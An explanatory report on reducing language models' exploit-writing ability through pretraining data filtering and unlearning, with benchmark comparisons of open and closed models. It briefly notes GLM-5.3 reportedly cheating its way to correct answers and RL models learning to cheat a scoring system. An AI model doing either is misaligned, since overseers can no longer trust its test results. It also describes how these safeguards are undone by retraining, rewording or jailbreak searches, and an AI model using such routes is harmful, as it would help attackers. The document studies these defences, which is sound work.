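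The claim that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models holds up fairly well on ExploitBench. K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in October, about the same as the leading US models' 76% average in July. By October, Opus 5.5 was at 91% and Astra at 100%. On ExploitGym, K3.1 Pro scored 20.7%, compared with 34.5% for Opus 5.5 and 42.4% for Astra. Still, the lag on ExploitBench is only three months, and The Decoder notes that AISI had earlier estimated a lag of four to seven months for open models.

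The aim is a weak rule for deciding what to release, though. It sets no upper limit, so an open model could be arbitrarily dangerous as long as some closed model was more dangerous. It also treats open and closed models as equally available to attackers. Opus 5.5 is better at writing exploits than K3.1 Pro, but an attacker has to get past its classifiers and may lose their account. Anyone running K3.1 Pro on their own computers faces neither obstacle.

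A fairer test is whether the release gave attackers a more capable model than they could already download. On xdev-bench-hard it did not, because DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored one task higher than the released K3.1 Pro. The unrestricted K3.1 Pro would have scored one task higher than DeepSeek's model, so the removals may have kept K3.1 Pro from setting a new record for open models, though one-task differences are too small to be sure.

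Other open models were improving at the same time. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests by Irregular that came out a few days before the K3.1 Pro weights. GLM-5.3 refused nothing and completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. A developer that holds back its own model gains less if others release equally capable ones.

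The same tests suggest that training on ordinary code may help a model with some security work. Irregular had planted flaws in open-source programs, and GLM-5.3 drew on memorized code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can spot the altered lines, even if security material was deleted from its training data. Memorization helps much less with real flaws, which are usually in the original code too.

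Moonshot may also have had legal reasons for caution. A week before the announcement, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities.

### After the weights came out

Moonshot put the weights on Hugging Face on 4 November. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the licence lets people modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model, and the two conditions the article describes apply only to large businesses.

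By then, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had found that K3.1 Pro scored higher on its cyber benchmarks than any other open-weight model. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's small lead on Moonshot's test, and it suggests that the release may have given attackers a more capable model than they could already download after all. Colville adds that K3.1 Pro, unlike Alibaba's Qwen models, refused none of the benchmark questions on safety grounds. This means that the removals are almost the only protection in the model itself.

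For now, the model's size is probably a bigger obstacle to restoring the lost skill than the removals are. The full weights are about 5.6 terabytes, and even a heavily compressed version needs about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. A well-funded criminal group could run the model on rented machines, but retraining it would take considerably more computing power and expertise.

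A relearning test on K3.1 Pro would have an unusually clear target, because Moonshot has published the score of the version that kept the cyber material. But on xdev-bench-hard, that version solved perhaps two more tasks than K3.1 Pro, so even a full recovery would be hard to distinguish from luck. ExploitGym would be a better benchmark, because it has hundreds of tasks and K3.1 Pro solves only about a fifth of them. Moonshot could make this test possible by running the unrestricted version on ExploitGym and publishing the score.

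## Experiments that filter what a model learns in pretraining

Moonshot filtered only the later stages of training. Several research groups have instead filtered the pretraining text and compared the resulting models with matched unfiltered ones, which is practical because their models are small. Most of these experiments removed text on biology or medicine, and none measured whether a model could write an exploit.

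### Dropping whole documents

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent language models from learning about biological threats. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in a mid-training stage.

The filter has two stages. A program first searches every document for terms on a blocklist that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need a further check, so they are kept. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it flags. The word search takes little compute, and because it clears most of the text, running the classifier took only about 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

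In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and dropped every pretraining document the word search had flagged, 8.4% of the total. This must have removed a lot of harmless science, but they saw no loss of ability outside biology. Anthropic reported a similar result in 2025, after using a classifier to remove harmful information and pretraining models on what was left.

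O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the original questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second set in which the model never sees the options side by side. On the second set, the filtered models did no better than chance.

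To test whether the models could relearn the filtered knowledge, they were trained for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about biological threats. The filtered models still resisted at the end, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had failed before a tenth of that training was done. Even training on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those later safeguards, but it did not give the filtered models the knowledge they lacked.

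The attack took only about 17 hours on two processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to train a model for 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing power. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and material about real weapons would be even harder to assemble.

The filter did not stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When the prompt included the relevant abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one answered well. Circuit breaking, a further safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, prevented models from using the supplied text this way. But no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who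 both retrained the model and supplied the text. If a model can search the web, filtering therefore protects mainly against misuse of information that is hard to find.

### Hiding single tokens

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole article, even if only one sentence is a problem. An article about growing vegetables in water, for example, might mention salmonella once. Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters from learning medicine while preserving what they learned about biology, the most closely related subject.

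The researchers labelled the tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable topic. They had one language model describe each feature of Google's Gemma 2 9B and another pick out the medical ones. About 600 remained after they discarded those with unreliable descriptions. A token counted as medical if it activated at least two of these features far more strongly than usual. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. This catches whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", in which only the last word is obviously medical.

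Labelling an entire training corpus this way would cost too much, so Rathi and Radford used 8.2 million labelled tokens to train a small classifier. The classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can appear in an article about medicine or one about computer security.

The researchers tried two ways of using the labels. With loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but is not trained to predict them. With removal, a placeholder replaces each medical token. Masking keeps the sentences intact, which helps the model learn from the rest of the text, but it lets the model pick up something about medicine from context. Removal hides more of the medical content but leaves gaps in the sentences.

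Rathi and Radford compared token filtering with document filtering on models with 521 million parameters, removing between 3% and 50% of the text. When both methods made the models equally worse at medicine, token filtering did less harm to their ability in biology.

Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal left the model about as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. For document filtering, the figure was about 1/30. This is probably because a small model improves on any subject mostly by learning how language works in general, while a larger model gains more from learning the subject itself, which the filter removes. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) suggest this explanation for their own similar results in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

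The factor of 7,000 describes a model that never sees the missing text. An attacker can supply that text, so the factor doesn't measure how hard the safeguard is to break. Marosi and Antal (2026) note in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* that retraining on less than 0.2% as many tokens as the model saw in pretraining was enough to undo the filtering.

Token removal also made it easier to teach the models to refuse medical questions. After a little refusal training, they declined these questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. But the model trained on filtered documents declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

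How well filtering works depends heavily on the labels. Rathi and Radford could make up for a poor classifier by setting it to remove anything slightly suspicious, but it then also removed more useful text. A classifier that O'Brien and colleagues developed could catch 98% of the hazardous biology only at a setting where more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

### Training a part of the network to be deleted

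With gradient routing, the developer leaves the dangerous text in the training data, but steers what the model learns from it into one part of the network and deletes that part afterwards. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (*Beyond Data Filtering*, 2025) developed a version called selective gradient masking.

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the training software computes a gradient for every parameter. The gradient shows which way and how strongly to adjust the parameter to reduce the error. Shilov and colleagues reserved a small share of the parameters in each layer for the subject they wanted to remove and sorted the training text into three groups.

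1. When the text is labelled as the unwanted subject, the whole network makes the prediction. The software calculates all the gradients, then sets those of the general parameters to zero. Only the reserved parameters change.
2. When the label marks text as harmless, the software switches off the reserved parameters during the prediction. The general parameters have to learn to manage without them.
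3. When the text has no reliable label, training proceeds as usual and any parameter can change.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero, which deletes what they hold.

The method tolerates bad labels because of the third group. Suppose the unwanted subject is biology. After enough labelled examples, the reserved parameters become the part of the network that deals with biology. When the model then trains on an unlabelled biology article, those parameters contribute much of the prediction, so they also receive the strongest gradients. Most of what the model learns from the article therefore ends up in the part that the developer will delete, an effect researchers call absorption.

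Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left the labels off a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabeled amount. A filter that missed the same stories would have let the model learn from all of them. The share of unlabeled Spanish that leaked into the general parameters also shrank as the models grew, although the largest model was still tiny.

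In a more realistic test, researchers removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general ability, gradient masking left the model worse at biology than filtering did. Gradient masking slowed general learning by about 6%. The model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same number as a model trained with a strict filter that had also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. Gradient masking therefore preserved more of the neighbouring subjects without making biology easier to restore.

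Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects. Their models have a small, separate module for each subject, which the developer can switch on or off, so one training run can produce a full version for vetted customers and a reduced version for everyone else. With labels on only half the training text, the reduced version predicted the removed subjects as well as the ordinary model had after 60% of its training. A model trained on filtered text did as well as the ordinary model had after 85%. The reduced version still had considerable knowledge of those subjects, but filtering had barely worked.

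Roland and colleagues add that Anthropic has not used the method in its production models. They also list the effect of non-random labelling errors as an open question. A classifier for hacking material would probably make such errors, because it would consistently miss the same sort of text, such as exploit techniques described in the language of ordinary systems programming. Absorption would work poorly on text that the network processes as ordinary programming.

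### How quickly a removed subject comes back

Besides filtering a subject out of the training text, a developer can train the model to be worse at predicting text on that subject, which can make the knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered out medical documents, then used some of them in an extra training step after every 50 ordinary ones. The extra step adjusted the parameters to make the model's predictions of medical text worse. At about a billion parameters, the model needed 20 times as much retraining to recover medical knowledge as one trained with filtering alone.

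The table compares relearning results from three studies.

| Study | Model size | Subject removed | Method | Retraining text needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biological threats | Document filter | More than 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Strict document filter | 92 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology | Gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
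| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Document filter | 0.1 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion | Medicine | Filter plus active suppression | 2.1 million tokens |

The two results for plain document filtering at the larger sizes differ by a factor of about 3,000, probably in large part because the researchers defined recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted a model as recovered once it could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, and a model can get partway there by learning how such papers are written. O'Brien and colleagues had the model answer questions, which requires knowing the facts. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the fastest training settings to attack each model, while O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks than theirs probably exist.

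*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a way of rescaling some of a model's parameters that leaves its answers unchanged but alters how fast it learns. After this rescaling, a filtered model from O'Brien and colleagues reached about the same accuracy on its retraining material as the unfiltered one. This suggests that some of the filtered model's measured resistance to retraining had little to do with missing information. It doesn't prove that the model recovered the missing knowledge equally well, because accuracy on the retraining material can partly reflect memorising.

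Even the best result from Glarou and Jaggi, 2.1 million tokens, is small in absolute terms. By their rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter, their largest model saw some 20 billion tokens in pretraining, so 2.1 million is about 0.01% of that. When the number of tokens starts very low, it can still be low after a twentyfold increase.

### Facts and skills

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small set of documents, such as which mutations let a bird flu virus spread through the air between mammals. Someone had to discover those mutations in a laboratory, so general reading does not reveal them. The team does not expect filtering to work for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

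Exploitation falls between the two. An exploit writer needs some specialised facts, but the work is mostly a skill that overlaps with ordinary programming. A developer can't filter out the code that teaches this skill, because the model needs the same code to learn programming.

The missing facts are also easier to replace than facts about a biological virus. A model that has never read about a browser's memory allocator can read the allocator's source code, which an attacker can supply, and then run the program in a debugger to see how it behaves. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data used supplied information well, and capable coding agents routinely work from such information.

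It is also harder to decide what to remove from code than from biological data, because biological filters can follow a list of organisms and code has no such list. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports, for example, that the genetic model Evo 2 was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), which tested a different training method, general text was enough to preserve a model's other abilities when the subject was biology. For cybersecurity, the training data also had to include thousands of documents on harmless or defensive security, because these were so similar to the hazardous ones that the model would otherwise tend to refuse both.

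### Experiments on code and security text

A few experiments from 2026 cover subjects closer to hacking. Roland and colleagues assigned one module of an 800-million-parameter model to cybersecurity and another to Lisp, a rarely used programming language. On average across these two subjects and two scientific ones, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering the training data, and general performance stayed close to normal. However, the cybersecurity text consisted of research papers, and the test measured how well the model predicted more of them, so a model could do worse on it and still be able to exploit a bug.

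Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, worked with much larger models that other developers had already trained. These are mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and send each token to only a few of them. Jin and colleagues added new experts, trained them on text about cyberattack and steered such text towards them. They then deleted these experts and applied a light round of unlearning. On WMDP-Cyber, a multiple-choice test about cyberattack, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model's score fell from 57.6% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its general-knowledge score fell by less than two points.

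The deletion also appeared to last. After further training on 250 million tokens of general instructions, the score was 27.3%. But Jin and colleagues kept the extra experts attached during this training and removed them afterwards, which resembles a developer finishing its own model before release. An attacker who downloads the reduced model would not have those experts, so new knowledge about attacks would go into the remaining parts. Jin and colleagues also did not test programming or exploitation.

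Marosi and Antal provide the best evidence about a programming skill. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on text from which they had removed 97% of the documents about the programming language Rust, while leaving the other languages in. When they asked it to write short Rust functions, 18% of its attempts compiled, compared with 45% for a model trained on unfiltered text. Having plenty of other code to learn from did not make up for the missing Rust.

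They then put the Rust documents back and continued training. The filtered model made up half of its deficit in predicting Rust terms with 2.1% of the Rust text that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same level. After extra training equal to 13% of the original run, 37% of the filtered model's functions compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model. The filtered model had evidently already learned most of what a Rust programmer needs to know and was missing the parts specific to Rust.

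At least one developer already filters security material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes excluding exploit collections, malware source code and operational hacking advice from the model's training data. In tests by Irregular, Beam was about as good at cyberattack as comparable open-weight models. This is disappointing if the other models had no such filter, but without an unfiltered version of Beam for comparison, nobody can tell whether the filter made it worse at cyberattack.

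### Would a filter weaken exploitation?

The best reason to expect a worthwhile effect from filtering is that a single failed step can ruin an exploit, so even a small loss of reliability at each step compounds. The Rust result shows that a filter can make a model noticeably less reliable at one kind of coding even when the model has seen a lot of other code.

A pretraining filter could also make later training less effective at teaching attacks. Reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that the model already tries occasionally. A model that has never read about a technique may not try it, which would leave no attempts to reward. Filtering would complement leaving hacking practice out of training, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

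Gradient routing might also work during reinforcement learning. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies it to small practice tasks in which a model can earn points by cheating the scoring system. After the researchers removed the part of the model that had absorbed the cheating, it no longer cheated but kept its improvement at the intended task. But cheating on small tasks is far simpler than exploiting a browser, and easier to tell apart from the behaviour the researchers wanted to keep.

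By contrast, chess experiments by Marosi and Antal suggest that a model can learn much of a skill without seeing any examples of it. They trained chess models only on games in which neither king is ever in check. They then showed the models a check for the first time and ranked the legal replies by the probability the models assigned to them. The top reply matched the human player's move in 65% to 68% of games, compared with 68% to 71% for models trained on ordinary games.

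These models had not firmly learned the rule that a player in check must deal with it. A related model, which saw checks but never trained on the replies, gave about half of its probability to moves that ignored the check. Its judgement about how to escape was good, but it often failed to treat escape as required. Marosi and Antal corrected most of this mistake by restoring the missing training, using less than 1% of what a new model would have needed. A strong programming model that has never seen an exploit could similarly have most of the judgement in place but lack a few rules.

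Relearning also takes less data as a model improves. Marosi and Antal withheld the capitals of countries from 7-billion-parameter models and restored them at different points in training. At three successive late points, one model needed 15%, 11% and then 1.8% of the data that a new model would have needed. Rathi and Radford found that the gap a filter leaves grows as models improve, so a developer who looked only at the gap would become more confident in the filter even as it became easier to undo.

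Filtering still withstood retraining better than unlearning did. Chess models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as much retraining to acquire it as models that had learned it and then had it removed.

A leaky filter would do worse than these experiments suggest. For replies to check and for capitals, Marosi and Antal found that a simple formula predicts the effect of withholding only part of the relevant training. If *f* is the share that gets through, then for models at the same level of general progress:

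odds of success = *f* × odds with all of the training + (1 − *f*) × odds with none of it

Suppose a model would succeed at some step of an exploit 80% of the time if trained on all the relevant material and 20% of the time if trained on none. The odds of success are then 4 and 0.25. If a filter misses a tenth of the material, the odds become 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is a success rate of 38%, nearly double the rate with none of the material. A filter that missed only a tenth would be a good one, because exploit techniques are scattered through manuals, bug reports and conference talks. The formula fitted several other skills poorly, however, so it may not hold for exploitation.

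Filtering pretraining data would probably make a model worse at exploiting vulnerabilities, mainly by removing specialised techniques, but would have much less effect on its ability to find them. The effect would be smaller and shorter-lived than for biology. Filtering would help most in a closed model, where an attacker can paste in text but can't freely retrain the model. With an open-weight model, an attacker's main obstacle would be finding good training material, and much more of that is public for hacking than for biological weapons.

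In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien singles out the open question of how well developers can filter out offensive cyber knowledge without harming other software engineering skills.

Testing whether filtering out exploit material works would take two versions of a programming model, one pretrained without that material and one with it. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. The researchers could compare them on coding, finding vulnerabilities and exploiting them, then retrain both on exploits to see how fast the gap closed. The models would need to be large, which makes the experiment difficult. Rathi and Radford chose medicine partly because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities, and a model of a few billion parameters would probably score close to zero on ExploitGym with or without a filter. A university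 group could start with much easier hacking exercises, but only a company that already trains large models could run the experiment on real exploits.

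## Experiments that remove knowledge from a trained model

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who finds a dangerous skill in a finished model. That developer can try unlearning, which needs only a small set of examples and a little further training. It is much harder to remove only that skill and to remove it permanently.

The developer starts with two collections of text. The forget set contains examples of what the model should lose, such as articles on exploit development, and the retain set contains examples of what it should keep. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, describe the general aim as finding the parameters that minimise a sum:

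total loss = average forget loss over the forget set + average retain loss over the retain set

The forget loss penalizes the model for doing well on the forget set, and the retain loss penalizes it for doing badly on the retain set. The simplest method, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the retain text well and the forget text badly. This is crude because there is no limit to how badly a model can predict text, so the training may ruin the model.

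### Scrambling what the model computes from hacking text

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), which researchers still use as a standard of comparison. It works on activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model computes for every token and passes to the next layer. RMU makes these numbers meaningless when the model reads hacking text and tries to keep them the same for everything else:

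forget loss = average over the forget set of ‖h(x) − c·u‖²

retain loss = average over the retain set of ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

- *x* is a token together with the text before it.
- *h(x)* is the list of activations that the model in training computes for *x* at one chosen layer.
- *h₀(x)* is the same list from a frozen copy of the original model.
- *u* is a random direction, chosen once. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) explains, researchers draw each of its numbers at random between 0 and 1 and scale the list to length 1.
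- *c* is a positive number that sets how far along *u* the target is.
- ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists.
- *α* sets how much the retain loss counts.

Suppose the forget set has one passage about leaking a memory address and another about scanning a network. Training pushes the activations for both towards the same point, *c·u*. The later layers then receive almost the same numbers for either passage, so they can't predict the next token. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) proposes a less restrictive aim, in which activations can still differ between passages as long as they carry no information about the next token.

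RMU updates only the chosen layer and the two before it, which saves memory.

In an earlier version of the method, called CUT, Li and colleagues calculated the direction instead of choosing it at random. They gave the model the prompts "You are a novice at penetration testing" and "You are an expert at penetration testing", and used the difference between the two sets of activations. When they tested CUT on Zephyr-7B, a small open model, its score on their multiple-choice hacking questions fell from 42.9% to 24.9%, about what guessing would achieve. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

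The unlearning mostly damaged knowledge close to its target. Zephyr kept most of its college-level computer science knowledge but lost much of its ordinary computer security knowledge. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia articles as the retain set, so nothing in the training protected the security knowledge. They had also collected harmless security text to use as a retain set, but found that unlearning worked better when the retain set was very different from the forget set. A developer who uses such text to protect defensive skills therefore also weakens the unlearning.

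### What a multiple-choice score can show

The cyber part of WMDP, the benchmark that Li and colleagues published with their method, has 1,987 questions with four options each. They cover four stages of an attack:

- reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target;
- weaponisation and vulnerability discovery, which includes reading source code and processor instructions, interpreting network packets and some very simple exploit writing;
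- exploitation, which here means launching an exploit with a ready-made toolkit;
- post-exploitation, or keeping control of a machine without its owner noticing.

Li and colleagues focus mostly on the second stage, which they consider the hardest. They acknowledge that a model with a high score may not be dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into an attack. But they think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker.

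That second inference is weaker for hacking than for biology, because a model can make up for missing facts by studying the target program, which it can't do in a quiz. The questions are useful mainly because small models can answer some of them but would score close to zero on a real exploit benchmark.

Some of the questions have little to do with attack. Easley and Farquhar (2025), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, had people review a sample of 128 and judged 20 of them harmless, including one that asks which command changes a file's permissions. A model that had forgotten only the dangerous material should still get many of those right. For the model they studied, Google's Gemma 2 9B, which scored 58% before unlearning, the expected result is:

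(108 × 25% + 20 × 58%) ÷ 128 ≈ 30%

If the model could answer all 20 harmless questions, it would score 37%. The same calculation gives about 28% for Zephyr. Its actual score of 24.9% suggests that it also lost knowledge of some everyday commands, which fits its decline in ordinary computer security.

### Changing how a model represents the question

Easley and Farquhar developed LIRA, a method meant to make questions about a forbidden subject produce the same kind of activations as harmless ones. For unlearning, they first train a classifier to tell from the activations partway through the model whether a question is about hacking. Then they train the model's middle layers to make the classifier less likely to flag hacking questions, while keeping the model's answers to general computing questions the same. They repeat both steps, retraining the classifier each round so that it can detect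 any traces left in the activations.

Gemma's score on the WMDP cyber questions fell from 58% to 37%, with almost no change on MMLU or in how well the model predicted answers to general computing questions. Easley and Farquhar call this optimal forgetting because 37% is at the top of the range they had calculated. But they stopped training once the score fell below 38%, so it was bound to end up near there. The small changes on the other two measures are more informative.

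Easley and Farquhar's comparison with RMU illustrates the trouble with multiple-choice tests. RMU lowered Gemma's score by 24.0 points, slightly more than LIRA's 21.2. But they also measured how badly each model predicted the correct answers when they were written out in full. This error rose by 5.4 with LIRA and only 1.7 with RMU, so the RMU model had kept more of the knowledge. The answers the RMU model wrote itself often contained strings of nonsense.

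Neither measure involves writing an exploit or fixing a program. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) still evaluates the removal of cyber knowledge by accuracy on the WMDP questions.

### Choosing what to forget

The forget set can matter as much as the method. Easley and Farquhar found that many documents in the WMDP cyber collection were copies of GitHub pages, with at most three useful sentences among the menus and buttons. They had another model turn the useful parts into questions and answers before trying to remove the knowledge.

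Zhu and colleagues had a model write the whole forget set. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini a subject, such as cybersecurity, and had it list 10 subfields. For each subfield, the model wrote 20 bullet points at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD, and then five short textbook chapters on every bullet point. They split the 4,000 chapters into sentences and kept the 20,000 longest.

They compared this synthetic textbook with four other forget sets. The table gives the results for RMU on Mistral 7B, a small open model. The last column averages the relative change on three general tests, including the maths test.

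| Forget set | WMDP cyber score | Primary-school maths score | Average change on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 41.5% | 50.2% | |
| WMDP's own collection | 24.4% | 48.2% | −1.8% |
| Synthetic textbook | 24.4% | 48.7% | −2.4% |
| Facts listed by a model from a keyword | 23.0% | 49.6% | −0.3% |
| Security text picked out of web data | 26.6% | 29.0% | −14.9% |
| Write-ups from hacking contests | 27.0% | 4.5% | −37.8% |

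The contest write-ups came from CTFTime, a website about capture-the-flag competitions. Unlearning them cut general ability by 14% to 38% in five of the six combinations of two models and three unlearning methods. With RMU on Llama 3 8B, the maths score was 1.8% afterwards.

Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning is sensitive to the quality of the forget set. Another possible reason is that contest write-ups and worked answers to maths problems both explain a solution step by step, so a method that scrambles the model's processing of one could easily scramble the other. If that is right, exploitation will be hard to remove without damaging reasoning, because the text that best demonstrates the skill is also the text most like ordinary reasoning. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because WMDP's own collection reduced Mistral's maths score to 3.7% when used with a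 different unlearning method.

The same procedure can also have different side effects on two models of similar size. After RMU with the WMDP collection, Mistral answered 64% of MMLU's computer security questions correctly, almost as many as before, while Llama 3 answered 25% correctly, the score expected from guessing.

A forget set from outside the model may also miss what the model knows. In *Reveal and Release*, Xie, Teng and colleagues (2025) therefore search for prompts that make a model produce varied examples of the unwanted behaviour, then use those examples as the forget set. A developer could build a forget set for exploitation from the successful exploits its model wrote on a benchmark. These would be accurate examples of the skill, but they would also contain a lot of good programming, so training the model to forget them could make it worse at programming in general.

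### Erasing particular programs

Research on unlearning code has mostly had aims other than making models worse at cyberattack. In *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025) wanted models to stop reproducing copyrighted programs, writing insecure code and recommending outdated functions. A model that has learned to avoid writing insecure code may still be able to attack it.

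Jiang and colleagues first tried four existing methods for removing knowledge on copyrighted code. The models forgot roughly 90% of the target code but lost more than 60% of their general coding ability. Some refused to write any code, some repeated the same token, and others wrote programs with broken syntax. The researchers suggest that code is easier to damage than prose because its syntax is strict and its parts depend on one another exactly. Their own method, PROD, lowers the probability of the unwanted code and moves that probability to other continuations that were already likely.

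*UNBIND* (Shan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the model's activations while it runs, without changing its parameters. It uses one direction in the activations to detect that the model is about to reproduce a target program, and a separate one to make the program's next token less likely. The adjustment applies only when the detector's signal passes a threshold. Each of the four main tests targeted 300 Python programs, and further tests used Java and JavaScript.

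The table shows some of their results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model. Reproduction measures how closely the model's output matches the wording of the target programs.

| Method | Cut in reproduction | Programming problems solved, out of 542 |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 303 |
| Gradient difference | 99.2% | 0 |
| RMU | 0.8% | 297 |
| PROD | 52.5% | 276 |
| UNBIND | 99.1% | 295 |

PROD did much worse here than in its inventors' tests, where it had the best balance between forgetting and usefulness. Methods often do worse when a rival team runs them, so UNBIND's figures need the same caution. If those figures are right, though, a model can forget particular programs almost completely and still write code nearly as well as before.

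Success at erasing particular programs doesn't carry over to erasing a skill. Shan and colleagues also tested the model on code that did a similar job to the erased programs, and its predictions were at most 0.5% worse. That would suit copyright holders and programmers, but a developer trying to remove exploitation needs the model to get worse at similar code too, since a model that has forgotten 300 published exploits but can still write new ones is about as dangerous as it was. An attacker could also switch UNBIND off in an open-weight model, because the full knowledge is still in the weights.

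### How much comes back

Li and colleagues thought their method removed knowledge. They trained simple classifiers to read the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did only slightly better than guessing. They also used a program to search for a string of characters that would jailbreak the 34-billion-parameter model Yi. The search jailbroke the original model within 50 steps, while the unlearned one still produced gibberish after 2,500. But they ran this search on only one question from each subject.

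Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, devised a better test of whether unlearning removes knowledge. If a model has lost 100 unrelated facts, teaching it 50 of them should not bring back the other 50. They retrained unlearned models on some of the removed facts and tested them on others that could not be guessed from the first set. On those other facts, the models recovered 88% of their accuracy from before unlearning. The information was evidently still in the weights, and unlearning had only made it hard to retrieve.

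For hacking, this means an attacker may not need a complete collection of exploit techniques. Retraining the model on a few common techniques could restore its knowledge of rarer ones the attacker has never heard of.

Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested RMU and another method. They found that rewording a question, or putting five worked examples before it, sometimes raised accuracy more than tenfold, so an attacker may not need to retrain the model. Training on unrelated text restored almost all of the original performance. If a company lets customers train a closed model on their own data, a customer with no interest in hacking could therefore undo the unlearning.

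One likely reason for the quick recovery is that RMU alters only three layers. The rest of the network is unchanged, including the later layers that turn activations about hacking into answers, so retraining only has to restore roughly the old activations. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) adds that RMU makes much of its change along the directions in which activations already vary most, where further training can easily reverse it. The paper proposes a variant that concentrates the change in the less prominent directions.

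LIRA doesn't solve the problem either. Easley and Farquhar acknowledge that it doesn't protect against an attacker who can retrain the model, and that the model may still contain the knowledge in a form it can't express.

### Copying the unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, asked whether better unlearning would fix this. They trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on only the English. The second model served as the ideal result of unlearning Korean. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically on both languages.

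When they trained both on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster. Perfect behaviour had not removed the knowledge from its weights.

Lee and colleagues also trained a third model to copy the ideal one, starting from random weights. It relearned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model. This suggests a way to make ordinary unlearning last. A developer first removes the skill from a model with ordinary unlearning, then uses distillation to train a fresh model on that model's outputs. The fresh model learns to behave like its teacher without inheriting the hidden knowledge, because it never receives the teacher's weights.

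This worked to some extent with all three unlearning methods tested, including RMU and gradient difference. In some cases the fresh model resisted relearning nearly as well as one trained on perfectly filtered data.

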